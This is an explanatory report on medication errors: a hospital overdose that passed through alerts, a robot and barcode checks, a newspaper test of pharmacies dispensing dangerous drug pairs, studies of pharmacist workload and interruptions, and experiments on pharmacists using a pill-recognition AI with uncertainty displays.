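Because the number she typed was also the strength of one tablet, the order came to one tablet for every kilogram the boy weighed. The pharmacist had asked her to fix a much smaller discrepancy. If the first order was for 5 mg/kg, for example, it came to about 193 mg, or 1.2 tablets, and rounding down to one tablet would have cut the dose by 17%. The safety procedure for correcting a small mismatch in a sound order gave the doctor a chance to make a far larger mistake.

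The software showed her an overdose alert, and she dismissed it. Colleagues had advised her to "just ignore the alerts", according to AHRQ's *Alert Fatigue* (2019). The order then went to the pharmacist, who, according to *The Pharmacist*, a chapter of Wachter's book, had to approve every medication order for the hospital's child patients. The software showed him an alert too, and he approved the order. The new order contained the number he had asked for, 160, which may have made the wrong unit harder to notice.

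The approved order went to a $7 million robot at a separate site. The robot normally puts all of a patient's medicines for 12 hours onto one plastic ring, according to UCSF (2011), but this single dose took up about six rings. The pharmacist, quoted on the technology writer Nicholas Carr's blog Rough Type, said nobody questioned it because technicians only sorted the robot's packages by location and put them in a bin. The pharmacist also said the hospital had stopped having a pharmacist check the robot because it was so accurate.

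The nurse who found the tablets in the bin had come to the hospital straight from nursing school about ten months earlier and was filling in on a ward she didn't know. The dose seemed large to her. WGBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) reports that she thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy, but decided against it. She scanned the first tablet, and the system showed that the order called for 38 more. She wondered whether the boy was in a research study, then unwrapped the tablets and gave them to him. His mother, who was in another room with his sick younger brother, had told him to expect a lot of pills before the procedure.

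The staff discovered the mistake only after the boy became anxious and slightly confused and said he felt "numb all over", according to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016). He had a grand mal seizure, a convulsion of the whole body, and stopped breathing. He survived but spent about an extra week in intensive care.

### What each check compared

| Step | What it compared | Result |
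|---|---|---|
| Alert to the doctor | The order with the software's dose limits | Mismatch, which the doctor dismissed |
| Order verification, with a second alert | The order with the dose limits and the pharmacist's own knowledge | Mismatch, but the pharmacist approved the order |
| Robot | The tablets packed with the order | Match |
| Technicians' sorting | The package's destination with the bin | Match |
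| Bedside scan | The tablet with the order | Match, with 38 more to give |
| Nurse's judgement | The dose with her experience | Mismatch, but she went ahead |

Every comparison with information outside the order revealed a problem, but checks against the order itself found none, because the robot and the scanner both treated the order as correct once the pharmacist had approved it. Wachter told Lean Blog that he had not realised the barcode scan worked this way until he analysed the case. UCSF had claimed more for the bedside scan in 2011, writing that nurses would scan medicines to verify "the correct dosage for the patient".

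The scan gave the nurse no evidence about whether the order was wrong, because the robot packed whatever the order called for. The tablets would match the order whether it was right or wrong, so if she thought there was an 80% chance of an error before the scan, the chance was still 80% after it. She did learn that she had the right drug in the right strength, but she had been worried about the number of tablets. A call to the pharmacist would have given her much better evidence, because he would have been more likely to confirm a correct order than this one.

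The order's history also reassured her. She knew that a doctor and a pharmacist had already handled it, and the barcode scan seemed to confirm it. But the doctor had signed the mistaken order, the pharmacist had missed the error, and the scan only repeated the order. The robot and the scanner made her more confident but gave her no information about whether the dose was right.

The usual way of counting a robot's errors has the same limitation. UCSF reported that its robotic pharmacy prepared 350,000 doses without an error while the hospital was phasing it in. The boy's 38½ tablets matched the order, so they would have counted as an accurate dose.

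### Whether a person filling the order would have stopped

Wachter and Carr both believe that the robot removed a human safeguard. Wachter says that in the past, a technician pouring the tablets out of a big jar would have stopped about halfway and asked the pharmacist what was going on. UCSF still filled some orders by hand. In *The Robot*, another chapter of the book, Wachter describes watching technicians in the pharmacists' room read a label and gather the medicine.

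The nurse's behaviour casts some doubt on Wachter's guess, because she handled every tablet, thought the number was strange and gave them anyway. But a technician would have had the pharmacist within reach and no scan to suggest that the dose was correct. The guess is therefore plausible, but it depends on how easy it was to ask a question as well as on whether anyone noticed the pile of tablets.

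The pharmacist's check that the hospital had dropped would also have passed the 38½ tablets, because they matched the order. But it might still have prevented the overdose, because someone who knew the correct dose would have seen six rings of one antibiotic. A person checking a product can notice problems outside the formal task, and a hospital that replaces the check with a more accurate machine may lose that benefit without ever having measured it.

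### The pharmacy and its software

The pharmacist was working in a small pharmacy on the seventh floor. Wachter says three colleagues shared the space and alerts kept appearing for other medicines. Rough Type lists distraction and sudden surges in workload among the problems that contributed to the overdose.

WHYY's *Diagnosing digital difficulties in medicine* quotes Wachter as saying that physicians received 30,000 to 40,000 medication alerts a month, or at least 1,000 a day. Pharmacists probably saw more. At the children's hospital that cut its alerts, pharmacists received three times as many as prescribers. At that ratio, the pharmacists here would have seen roughly 100,000 a month.

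Little on the screen showed the doctor that the unit was wrong. The ordering system was also fairly new, since UCSF had planned for doctors to start entering prescriptions directly in 2012. Wachter told WGBH that it usually takes months or even years to work out the problems in a new hospital computer system, and that patients might be wise to avoid a hospital that has just installed one.

### Four explanations

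One explanation is that individuals were careless. The doctor overlooked the unit, the pharmacist approved nearly 39 times the dose he had asked for, and the nurse did not act on her doubts. Wachter finds the doctor's slip the least interesting part of the story, because people will always make such slips. But in the same interview, he complains about hospitals that blame "the system" when half their staff don't clean their hands despite having a gel dispenser every three feet.

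By that standard, choosing the wrong unit was an honest slip. Dismissing the alerts is harder to classify, because the doctor and the pharmacist each clicked past a warning, but the doctor did so as her colleagues had told her to. Three competent people failed one after another, which suggests that replacing them would not have made the next patient much safer.

A poor interface explains the origin of the error better than carelessness does. If the screen had required the doctor to choose a unit, or had displayed "38.5 tablets" in large type before she signed, she would probably have noticed the mistake. A review on The Health Care Blog notes that some people online blamed UCSF for setting up the software badly, but argues that this doesn't excuse Epic or its competitors. Wachter contrasts medical software with the cockpit of the Boeing 777, which pilots tested for thousands of hours with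 the engineers sitting behind them. But the interface doesn't explain why two people dismissed accurate warnings about the order, and doctors will enter wrong doses for other reasons even on the best screens.

The usual explanation for the dismissals is the number of alerts. AHRQ attributes the overdose in large part to the advice to ignore alerts. If the pharmacist clicked through out of habit, fewer alerts might have made him more likely to read this one. The effect might have been small, since pharmacists at the children's hospital still overrode most alerts after the cuts.

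The pharmacist's reasoning is also uncertain. Mark Graban, who had read Wachter's book and interviewed him for Lean Blog, recalled that the pharmacist thought the doctor was good and must be following some new protocol. If so, the pharmacist noticed the strange dose but explained it away, and removing other alerts would have made little difference because he still would have needed a reason to call and question the order.

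Carr mostly emphasizes trust in automation. He argues that the sealed, barcoded packages made the dose look official and almost guaranteed that the nurse would reject her own doubts. Wachter similarly told WGBH that people defer to technology because they are used to it "being righter than we are". The nurse's decision is a clear example of automation bias, but this explanation doesn't fit the doctor and the pharmacist, who went wrong by disregarding the software.

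People at the hospital evidently trusted some of its machines much more than others. Experience probably justified this, if scans were usually reliable and most alerts were pointless. On this order, however, the alert was one of the few that mattered, and the scan was accurate but didn't assess the dose. General advice to trust computers less would have helped the nurse but misled the doctor. Teaching staff what each machine compares would have been more useful.

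The four explanations mostly concern different steps, so they can all be partly true. The interface led to the wrong order, the large number of alerts made the order easy to approve, and trust in the barcode helped the overdose reach the patient. People made mistakes throughout, but the conditions they worked in made each mistake more likely.

### Ways to stop a similar order

UCSF did not fire anyone. It decided to discuss the case openly after learning that other hospitals were having similar trouble with their new systems. The staff, the boy and his mother agreed to take part. Wachter needed permission from UCSF and Epic to publish the screenshots. Such openness helps other hospitals learn from the error, though it doesn't by itself prevent another one.

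AHRQ recommends showing fewer unimportant alerts, making serious ones look different and letting only the serious ones interrupt. These changes would make a warning easier to notice, but they rely on someone heeding it. A firmer approach is for the software to refuse any dose above a fixed multiple of the usual one. A limit of ten times the usual dose would leave doctors plenty of room for unusual treatments and would still have blocked this order, which was nearly four times the limit.

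Someone has to set a hard limit for every drug and keep it up to date, and a doctor with a genuine exception needs a way to override it. If exceptions are common, staff may start overriding limits as automatically as they dismiss alerts. A very high limit should keep exceptions rare, but it would miss a threefold or fivefold overdose, so a pharmacist would still have to review the order.

A hospital could also build a dose limit into the robot and the bedside scanner. They would then check the tablets against something besides the approved order, and could catch a mistake the pharmacist had missed. The limit would have to come from a separate source to be of much use, because a single wrong entry in a shared database could disable it in every machine.

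Wachter still thinks computers have made hospitals safer overall, and one overdose is not evidence against that. Paper orders led to errors too, such as pharmacists misreading handwritten doses. But hospitals that automate the later steps depend more on order verification, because fewer people can notice afterwards that an approved order makes no sense.

### A bypassed check at Vanderbilt

In December 2017, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville meant to give a patient Versed, a sedative, but took vecuronium from a ward cabinet and gave that instead. Vecuronium paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing, and the patient died. No doctor had ordered the drug for this patient, and no pharmacist had approved it.

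According to staff statements quoted in ZDoggMD's *Incident Report 203*, the mistake emerged after colleagues had restored the patient's heartbeat. The nurse told a doctor that the patient had received Versed a few minutes earlier. A second nurse then asked whether "this" was the medicine the patient had been given, and pointed out that it was vecuronium.

At Vanderbilt, the drug did not match the order, so a simple comparison could have revealed the error before the nurse gave the injection. The hospital needed to make that comparison harder to skip. In San Francisco, a stricter rule against skipping checks would not have helped, because the pharmacist had reviewed the order and the nurse had scanned the tablet.

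## Dangerous drug pairs sold at 255 pharmacies, and the effect of workload

The San Francisco pharmacist approved a dangerous order with an alert on his screen, but one case can't show how often pharmacists let such orders through. A Chicago Tribune test published in December 2016 gives some idea. Reporters took prescriptions for drugs that are dangerous together to 255 pharmacies, and 52% of the pharmacies sold both drugs without a warning.

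### How the reporters ran the test

The test described in *Pharmacies miss half of dangerous drug combinations* (Roe, Long and King, 2016) took two years. Daniel Malone and John Horn, who taught pharmacy at the universities of Arizona and Washington, helped choose five pairs of drugs. All the drugs had been on the market for years, and both professors thought pharmacists should easily catch the interactions. *Is Your Pharmacist Dispensing Deadly Drug Combinations?*, from The People's Pharmacy, lists the pairs.

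| Pair | What the drugs treat | Danger when taken together |
|---|---|---|
| Clarithromycin and ergotamine | Infection; migraine | Narrowed blood vessels, stroke |
| Clarithromycin and simvastatin | Infection; high cholesterol | Muscle breakdown, kidney failure |
| Colchicine and verapamil | Gout; high blood pressure | Muscle breakdown |
| Ciprofloxacin and tizanidine | Infection; muscle spasm | Low blood pressure, slow heartbeat, fainting |
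| Griseofulvin and a contraceptive pill | Fungal infection; contraception | Unplanned pregnancy |

A Chicago doctor, Steven Fox, wrote the prescriptions. Fifteen reporters presented them under their real names and answered questions truthfully, according to CJR's *How The Chicago Tribune used ‘rock-solid science’ to shake up pharmacies* (2017). They handed in the two prescriptions together or a couple of days apart, so the pharmacy had the information it needed to find the interaction.

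A pharmacy passed if the pharmacist either tried to contact Fox about the interaction or warned the reporter. This was more lenient than the state's rules, under which a pharmacist who detects a serious interaction must contact the doctor and is then supposed to alert the patient. A printed leaflet in the bag did not count as a warning. Some leaflets don't mention specific interactions, and many patients throw them away unread.

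The test avoids two weaknesses of the planted-error studies described earlier. The pharmacists did not know they were being tested, and each met the dangerous pair during an ordinary day's work, so errors were no more common than usual. If a pass counts as detecting the error, the detection rate was 48%, well below the 79% for wrongly filled doses in Boston. But the tasks were very different, because the Boston pharmacists compared a product with an order, while the Chicago pharmacists had to notice a problem in an otherwise correct order and then speak up about it.

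The reporters did not include harmless pairs, so they could not measure false alarms. A pharmacist who warned every customer about every combination would have passed each time.

### Differences between chains

Independent pharmacies did worst and Walgreens did best. The figures below come from Drug Topics' *Pharmacists dispensing dangerous drug combos*, MedCity News' *How is this still a thing?* and Becker's Hospital Review's *Chicago pharmacies often sell risky drug combinations without warning customers*.

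| Pharmacy | Sold the pair without a warning |
|---|---|
| Independents | 72% |
| CVS | 63% |
| Target | 62% |
| Kmart | 60% |
| Costco | 60% |
| Wal-Mart | 43% |
| Jewel-Osco | 43% |
| Mariano's | 37% |
| Walgreens | 30% |
| All 255 | 52% |

The reporters visited 30 stores in each of seven chains. They stopped testing Target when CVS took over its pharmacies. Judging from the published percentages, they had visited about 13 Target stores by then, along with about 32 independents. With 30 stores per chain, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 49% for Walgreens and from 44% to 80% for CVS. Walgreens probably was better than CVS, although the gap between the best and worst of several small samples tends to exaggerate the real difference. The samples are too small to rank the chains in between reliably.

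Roe and colleagues suggest that the emphasis on speed may explain the failures. CVS measured whether its pharmacies filled prescriptions by the promised time and ranked the pharmacies against one another, and several current and former CVS pharmacists said this distracted them from safety checks. In a 2012 survey of 673 pharmacists by the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, nearly two thirds worked at stores that tracked how long prescriptions took, and about a quarter worked for companies that guaranteed short waits.

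But independent pharmacies, which have no head office ranking them on speed, had the highest failure rate, so corporate targets can't be the whole explanation. Independents may have had older software or fewer staff, or their owners may have felt just as much pressure to keep customers from waiting.

### Where the warnings were lost

The test recorded only what the pharmacy finally did. A reporter at the counter could not see whether the software raised an alert, whether the pharmacy had switched off that kind of alert, or whether someone saw an alert and dismissed it. The People's Pharmacy states that every pharmacist in the test got some kind of computerised warning, but gives no evidence.

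Pharmacy software has missed well-known interactions before. Sandson, in *Drug-Drug Interactions*, describes a 2001 study that gave nine programs the records of six fictitious patients whose medicines included 16 well-established interactions. The programs detected 44% to 88% of them. Software had probably improved by 2016. If it still missed 12% of the Tribune's pairs, as the best of those programs did, missing alerts could account for about 30 of the roughly 130 failures. In the other 100 cases, the pharmacists would have had a warning but done nothing that the reporter or Fox noticed.

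The remedy depends on why the pharmacy sold the dangerous pair. If no alert appeared, the software needs a better database or different settings. If the pharmacist dismissed the alert by habit, fewer false alarms might help. If the pharmacist had no time to read it, the store needs more staff.

Ordinary customers may be less protected than the reporters were. The reporters brought both prescriptions to one store, but a patient who buys the two drugs at different stores may depend on the pharmacist to ask what other medicines they are taking, which pharmacists in the test rarely did.

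### An earlier test with a lethal pair

Cavuto and colleagues had run a similar test in Washington, D.C., published in 1996. Sandson recounts that they presented prescriptions for the antibiotic erythromycin and the allergy drug terfenadine at 50 pharmacies. Doctors already knew that the combination could fatally disturb the heart's rhythm, and terfenadine later left the US market. Forty-eight of the 50 pharmacies used software designed to prevent drug interactions, but 16 (32%) readily filled both prescriptions.

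The researchers then asked the 16 pharmacists who had filled the prescriptions whether there was any problem with taking the two drugs together, and nine said there wasn't. Haste alone doesn't explain these answers well, because the question had drawn their attention to the combination. Some of the nine may not have known about the interaction, and others may have trusted the software to have stopped them. A pharmacist in a hurry might also have answered without looking it up.

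The failure rate was lower than in Chicago 20 years later, but the tests differed too much to show that pharmacists had become worse. Cavuto's team used one notorious pair and always presented the two prescriptions together, whereas the Tribune used five pairs and sometimes presented the two prescriptions days apart. A Therapeutic Research Center newsletter for pharmacists called the 1996 test "not a particularly good study", but advised readers to use the publicity to ask their managers for time and help.

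### The replies and the promised changes

The profession mostly accepted the Tribune's result. Thomas Menighan, who led the American Pharmacists Association, called it alarming in *My letter to the Chicago Tribune*. He blamed pharmacists' limited access to patient records, insurers paying by volume, and companies pressing pharmacists to work fast. Limited access to records is a real problem in general, but it doesn't explain these failures well, because both prescriptions in each pair went to the same pharmacy.

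Mariano's, the local supermarket chain, replied that its pharmacists consider the patient's age, history and other conditions when judging an interaction. A pharmacist can have good reason to fill an interacting pair, but would normally speak to the patient or the doctor when making that judgement, and either conversation would have counted as a pass. *How good are we?*, an article in the trade magazine Drug Topics, pointed out that almost half of the pharmacies (48%) had caught the problem and intervened. It also reports that the two professors regarded the pairs as "no-brainers", which makes that pass rate harder to defend.

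CVS, Walgreens and Wal-Mart promised changes that would affect 22,000 stores and 123,000 pharmacists and technicians. CVS gave the most specific plan. For the most dangerous alerts, its software would block the release of the drug until the pharmacist certified that they had consulted the patient or the prescriber. Walgreens said more generally that it would speed up improvements already under way and reinforce the importance of patient consultations.

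A block like this is harder to dismiss than an ordinary alert, but it does nothing when the software fails to detect the interaction. It also depends on pharmacists certifying honestly. Doctors in Riyadh who had to give a reason for an override often typed nonsense, and a pharmacist with a queue at the counter could certify a conversation that never happened. To find out how often pharmacists do this, CVS would have to compare certifications with what patients remember, or repeat the Tribune's test.

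### Workload in pharmacy records

Malone, one of the professors who advised the Tribune, had already studied whether busier pharmacies let through more dangerous drug pairs. *Pharmacist workload and pharmacy characteristics* (Malone, Abarca and colleagues, 2007) combined a survey of 672 community pharmacies with their insurance claims from the first three months of 2003. The average pharmacy filled 1,375 prescriptions a week with 1.2 pharmacists on duty. If it was open 80 hours a week, each pharmacist handled about 14 prescriptions an hour, or one every four minutes.

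The odds of dispensing a pair of drugs that could interact rose by about 3% for each unit of pharmacist workload. If the unit is one more prescription per pharmacist per hour, a pharmacist who handles 24 an hour instead of 14 would have odds about a third higher (1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34). This modest effect is far too small to account for the difference between Walgreens and CVS on its own.

Claims data include drug pairs that a pharmacist approved knowingly, perhaps after calling the doctor, and they don't record warnings to patients. Busy pharmacies may also serve sicker people who need more drugs. Either problem could make the effect of workload look larger or smaller than it is.

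In a study published in 2015, Gorbach and colleagues examined the work of 50 pharmacists at a large Houston hospital, who verified 1,887,751 orders between July 2011 and June 2012. The hospital's voluntary reporting system recorded 92 errors that the pharmacists had missed or made. *Evaluating Risk Factors to Commit Medication Errors in Hospital Pharmacy Operations*, a University of Houston thesis with the same data, gives the rate as 4.87 errors per 100,000 orders.

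The error rate rose with the number of orders a pharmacist verified per shift. *What Makes Pharmacist Mistakes More Likely?* (Ross, 2015) gives rates of 2.58 for 100 to 200 orders, 8.44 for 201 to 400 and 11.11 for more than 400. The article labels these as errors per 100 shifts, but that can't be right. Even if every shift in the lowest group had 200 orders, 2.58 errors per 100 shifts would be 12.9 per 100,000 orders, more than twice the overall rate of 4.87. The figures make sense as errors per 100,000 orders, since the overall rate then falls between the lowest and the highest. If so, a pharmacist on the busiest shifts was about four times as likely to let a reported error through on any given order as one in the lowest group, and the rise isn't simply a result of handling more orders.

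At 400 orders in an eight-hour shift, a pharmacist has 72 seconds for each. Pharmacists in the busiest group had less time than that, even if they took no breaks or phone calls.

The 4.87 figure is a minimum because it includes only errors that someone noticed and reported. Missed interactions are especially likely to go uncounted, because a patient who falls ill a week later may never connect the illness with the order. Nobody counted the bad orders that the Houston pharmacists stopped, so the study can't provide a detection rate. The effect of workload is also uncertain because it was measured from reported errors. If pharmacists on busy shifts have less time to file reports, the real increase in errors is steeper than the recorded one.

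The errors were unevenly spread among the pharmacists. Drug Topics' *Pharmacist error rate rises as workload climbs* (2015) reports that 31 of the 50 made at least one. If all 50 had been equally likely to make each error, about 42 would have made at least one. Some pharmacists may have been less careful than others or verified more orders. Experience made no statistically significant difference.

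*Workload of pharmacists and the performance of pharmacy services*, a study of two large Taiwanese medical centres from 2012 to 2018, suggests that heavy workloads have a more consistent effect on how pharmacists judge orders than on how accurately they fill them. Pharmacists handled an average of 52 prescriptions per working day. In months with a higher workload, they made fewer suggestions to doctors about prescriptions. If the estimate is for one extra prescription a day, three more a day were associated with about 6% fewer suggestions.

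Over the whole period, dispensing errors were surprisingly less common in busier months, but from 2016 to 2018 they were slightly more common in those months. Other changes at the hospitals could have affected both workload and errors, so the reversal is hard to interpret. The effect of workload on suggestions was similar in both periods. This fits with how the work is organised, because a prescription can't leave the pharmacy until someone fills it, but a busy pharmacist can skip a call to the doctor without anyone noticing.

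### Speed and interruptions in simulations

Experiments can separate the effect of workload from other differences between pharmacies. Reilley, Grasha and Schafer (2002), in *Workload, Error Detection, and Experienced Stress in a Simulated Pharmacy Verification Task*, trained 102 people of college age to check prescriptions for errors. Participants had two hours to check either 72 orders (100 seconds each) or 120 (60 seconds each). Detection was modestly worse at the faster pace, and participants had particular trouble spotting data entry mistakes. They did not report feeling significantly busier or being in a worse mood at the faster pace. If pharmacists respond the same way, they can't rely on feeling rushed as a sign that they are missing more errors.

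Working slowly can also lead to errors. In *Psychosocial Factors, Workload, and Human Error in a Simulated Pharmacy Dispensing Task* (Grasha and Schell, 2001), people filled 42 orders in either 70 or 80 minutes. They made more data-entry errors at the slower pace and chose more wrong products at the faster pace. These people were filling orders rather than checking them, and even the slower pace allowed less than two minutes per order, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about a pharmacist with too little to do. A *Pharmacy Times* (2002) overview of Grasha's research reports that people detected fewer mistakes the longer they worked without a break, and that pharmacists made 21% fewer errors when they periodically checked their own work.

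The evidence on interruptions is weaker than many reports of it suggest. *The effects of mental workload on medicines safety in a community pharmacy* (Family, 2013) gives the full results of the British test in which pharmacists checked 50 items, containing five errors, in two batches of 25. One group was interrupted six times per batch, for example by being phoned and asked what eight times fourteen is, or by the experimenter looking round the door. A second group had to remember one two-digit number while checking, and a third had to remember six. Each group had 26 pharmacists.

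| Group of pharmacists | Errors caught, first batch | Second batch | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered one number | 88% | 76% | 83% |
| Remembered six numbers | 90% | 75% | 82% |
| Interrupted | 90% | 70% | 81% |
| Not interrupted | 80% | 90% | 85% |

Overall, neither the interruptions nor the harder memory task made a statistically significant difference. The Pharmaceutical Journal reported that interruptions cut accuracy from 90% to 70%, but those figures come from the second batch alone. In the first batch, the interrupted pharmacists were ten percentage points more accurate than the others.

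The uninterrupted group also differed from the others in having no countdown clock. It was the only group of pharmacists to improve in the second batch, and the three groups with a clock all got worse, so time pressure may have mattered more than the interruptions. With only five errors to find, though, one unusually difficult item could have changed these percentages a lot. Tiredness doesn't explain the pattern well, because students doing the memory tasks improved from about 70% to 80% between batches.

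To study interruptions, Flynn, Barker and colleagues (1999) filmed 14 pharmacists and 10 technicians at a hospital's outpatient pharmacy for 23 days in 1992. An investigator compared 5,072 filled prescriptions with the doctors' orders. The team found errors in 6.65% of the sets of prescriptions that were interrupted and 5.67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The number of interruptions in each half-hour was associated with errors, but this may be an effect of workload, since a busy half-hour brings both more interruptions and more work. Flynn and colleagues also suggest that people who return to a task after an interruption look over what they have done and catch some of their own mistakes.

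Cutting interruptions may still be worthwhile, because they take time as well as attention. A review of 51 studies, described in Monash University's *The distraction dilemma*, found up to 20 interruptions an hour but few attempts to reduce them. At that rate, a pharmacist has an average of three minutes between interruptions, less than the four minutes available per prescription in the 2003 survey.

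### Whether automation lightened the load

Automation reduces the work in each prescription, but employers decide how many prescriptions each pharmacist handles. Suppose a pharmacist spends three minutes filling each prescription and one minute reviewing it, and so handles 15 an hour. If a machine takes over the filling and the volume stays the same, the pharmacist has four minutes for each review. If the employer raises the volume to 60 an hour, the pharmacist again has one minute for each review and makes four times as many judgements. The store is far more productive, but patients are no better protected against dangerous drug pairs, and probably less protected if Houston's pharmacists are a guide.

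At the Wisconsin pharmacy where technicians took over the final check, pharmacists spent more time with patients. Pharmacists at chain pharmacies described assembly-line conditions to the Tribune, with staff hurrying to fill hundreds of prescriptions a day.

Malone and colleagues found that pharmacies with sophisticated telephone systems or online ordering and refill requests were more likely to dispense interacting drug pairs. These technologies bring prescriptions in faster but don't help pharmacists evaluate them faster. But busy pharmacies have more reason to buy such systems, so the technology may be a sign of high volume rather than its cause.

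The same study found a higher risk where pharmacists could adjust the sensitivity of interaction alerts or see detailed drug information on the screen, although both features would be expected to help. Some pharmacies may have set the sensitivity too low, or pharmacies that already had many interacting prescriptions may have chosen more elaborate software because of them. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations.

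### Rules on workload and warnings

In 2013, before the Tribune's test, the National Association of Boards of Pharmacy, which represents the state regulators, called on states to prohibit or restrict company policies that measure how fast pharmacists work. It said that state law had changed little by late 2016. After the test, its director, Carmen Catizone, urged states to make pharmacies' errors public and to require pharmacists to counsel patients, and called for research into minimum staffing. Illinois required pharmacies only to ask whether a customer wanted advice, and the question could be as brief as "Any questions?"

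Early in 2017, Illinois governor Bruce Rauner proposed making pharmacists tell patients about risky combinations and sending "mystery shoppers" to test whether they did, according to ProPublica. Legislators also began drafting minimum staffing requirements. From 2020, Illinois law limited pharmacists' shifts to 12 hours and guaranteed them breaks. In 2021, California passed a law banning quotas for pharmacists in chain stores. A second California law, from 2023, set staffing requirements and made community pharmacies report medication errors to an outside body. In 2024, Ohio's pharmacy board fined CVS over understaffed stores.

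A quota ban removes one source of pressure but doesn't add staff, and it can't help independent pharmacies, which had the highest failure rate in the Tribune's test. A limit on shift length reduces fatigue but doesn't slow the pace of work. Staffing requirements more directly increase the time available for each prescription, provided that the extra staff take over some of the pharmacist's work and the store doesn't respond by accepting more prescriptions.

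Compulsory error reports are a poor way to judge whether any of this works. The count may well rise in the first years because pharmacies are reporting more, even if they are making fewer errors. And a pharmacist who doesn't notice an interaction has nothing to report. Inspectors posing as customers avoid both problems, because they know which prescriptions are dangerous before handing them over. They could also include some harmless pairs, to find out whether the pharmacies that give the most warnings are the best at spotting danger.

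## Experiments with pharmacists and an AI that recognises pills

A program that recognises pills in a photograph can examine the tablets in the bottle, whereas a barcode scanner only compares codes. Researchers at the University of Michigan built such a program and tested it with 80 licensed pharmacists in two experiments. In the first, pharmacists caught more wrongly filled bottles with the AI's advice than without it. The researchers also concluded that seeing the AI's level of certainty protected pharmacists against its mistakes, but that conclusion rests on very few decisions. According to the second experiment's registration, reproduced in MedPath's *Preventing Medication Dispensing Errors in Pharmacy Practice with Interpretable Machine Intelligence*, pharmacists had no AI support of this kind in practice at the time.

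### How the program identifies a pill

A mail-order pharmacy that ships to all 50 US states supplied about 433,000 photographs for training the program. Its robot had taken them over the course of a year, photographing the inside of each bottle from above after filling it and before capping it. Each photograph came with the National Drug Code, which identifies the drug product. Most earlier programs worked from pictures of the front and back of single pills, whereas pills in a bottle lie in a pile and partly hide one another.

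Lester, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Performance evaluation of a prescription medication image classification model*, tested an early version of the program on 65,274 photographs, and it named the right product in 99.1% of them. Of the 571 photographs it got wrong, 35 didn't show the pills properly. In two thirds of the others, it named a pill of the same colour and shape. It mistook one company's amiodarone, a heart drug, for allopurinol, a gout drug, in 21 of 31 photographs. Another company's 30 mg and 40 mg paroxetine tablets are both round and blue with an M on one side, and differ only in size and in whether the other side is marked N3 or N4. Pharmacists probably struggle with such pairs too, so their errors and the program's are unlikely to be independent.

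Some mix-ups are much more dangerous than others. *Rethinking Cost-sensitive Classification in Deep Learning via Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2022) describes a way to train a network to avoid the worst ones. The method alters training pictures to make dangerous mix-ups as likely as possible, then trains the network on them, which makes it less likely to make those mix-ups.

The program used in the experiments with pharmacists estimates the uncertainty of each identification. It analyses each photograph 50 times, each time with a random selection of the network's internal connections switched off. Each run produces a probability for every product the network can identify, and the program picks the product with the highest average. The probabilities are similar across the 50 runs when the photograph is clear, but vary more when two products look alike.

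The software then compares the product it has identified with the one on the prescription, and shows the result in four boxes for imprint, colour, shape and score line. It advises accepting the bottle if all four boxes are green, and rejecting it otherwise. A red cross beside "colour" therefore means that the identified product has a different colour from the prescribed one, not that the software measured the pills' colour and found it wrong.

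The researchers call the display "black-box" help when it shows only the four boxes. Their "uncertainty-aware" help adds a histogram, a bar chart of the 50 probabilities for the product the program picked. One tall green bar means the probabilities were consistently high, while short bars spread out in several colours mean they weren't. Pharmacists asked to see these probabilities when the researchers were designing the display.

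### The 2023 experiment

*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reports the first experiment, which 30 pharmacists completed on their own computers between January and May 2023. Each pharmacist saw a reference photograph of the ordered drug beside a photograph of a filled bottle, and clicked to accept or reject the bottle. They checked 100 bottles without the AI's help and 100 with it, in random order. When the AI helped, half the pharmacists saw only the boxes and half also saw the histogram. In each set of 100, 24 bottles held the wrong drug.

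At its normal accuracy of about 98.5%, the AI would have made only one or two mistakes in 100 bottles. To see how pharmacists handled mistakes, the researchers included extra photographs that the program had actually misidentified, so that it named only 79 of the 100 products correctly. Its advice was right for 82 bottles, because in three cases it mistook one wrong drug for another and still rejected the bottle. Of the 18 bottles on which its advice was wrong, 16 were correct bottles that it rejected and 2 were wrong bottles that it approved.

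| Bottle and advice | Bottles per pharmacist | Right decisions, unaided | Right decisions, boxes only | Right decisions, with histogram | Time, boxes only | Time, with histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug, AI rejects | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% | 6.3 s | 5.4 s |
| Wrong drug, AI approves | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 7.7 s | 5.8 s |
| Right drug, AI approves | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% | 5.1 s | 4.8 s |
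| Right drug, AI rejects | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% | 9.3 s | 7.6 s |

The table repeats the unaided figures because those bottles came without advice, so there is only one figure for wrong drugs and one for right drugs. The paper lists the times without labels, so the table matches them correctly only if they follow the order of the paper's chart.

The AI's wrong rejections led pharmacists to reject more correct bottles. Pharmacists working alone rejected about 5% of correct bottles. When the AI wrongly recommended rejection, they rejected 14% with the histogram and 19% without it. Those figures come from 480 decisions. The pharmacists still overruled about five in six of the wrong rejections.

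The improvement over unaided checking is less certain, because the pharmacists checked different bottles without the AI. If those photographs were harder, the AI will look more helpful than it was. The 2021 paper by Lester and colleagues cites an earlier simulation in which unaided people caught between 88% and 94% of wrong fills, well above the 81% in this experiment.

### Did the histogram protect against bad advice?

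Lester and colleagues conclude in the 2025 paper that the histogram acted as a safeguard when the AI approved a wrong drug, since pharmacists who had it caught 83.3% of those errors, compared with 76.7% for the others. But each group had only 15 pharmacists, who each saw two such bottles, so the group with the histogram made 25 correct decisions out of 30 and the group without it made 23. If the histogram made no difference, a gap of two or more decisions would still occur about three times in four. Everyone also saw the same two bottles, so the result depends on the peculiarities of two photographs.

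The histogram doesn't seem to have warned anyone about those two bottles either. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Marshall and colleagues, 2025) analyses the same experiment and describes the histograms for the wrong approvals as showing high certainty. A pharmacist who relied on the display would have had more reason to approve the wrong drug.

These two bottles are also poor evidence of automation bias. The two groups together caught 48 of the 60 errors that the AI had approved, or 80%, almost the same as the rate for pharmacists working without advice on other bottles. The AI's approval may have made no difference if the two bottles were unusually hard, or it may have misled several pharmacists if the bottles were easy. To find out, the researchers would have needed to show other pharmacists the same bottles without advice.

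### Total catches and false alarms

The AI was right about most of the wrong bottles, so its two wrong approvals have little effect on the total detection rate. The following totals weight the published percentages by the number of bottles.

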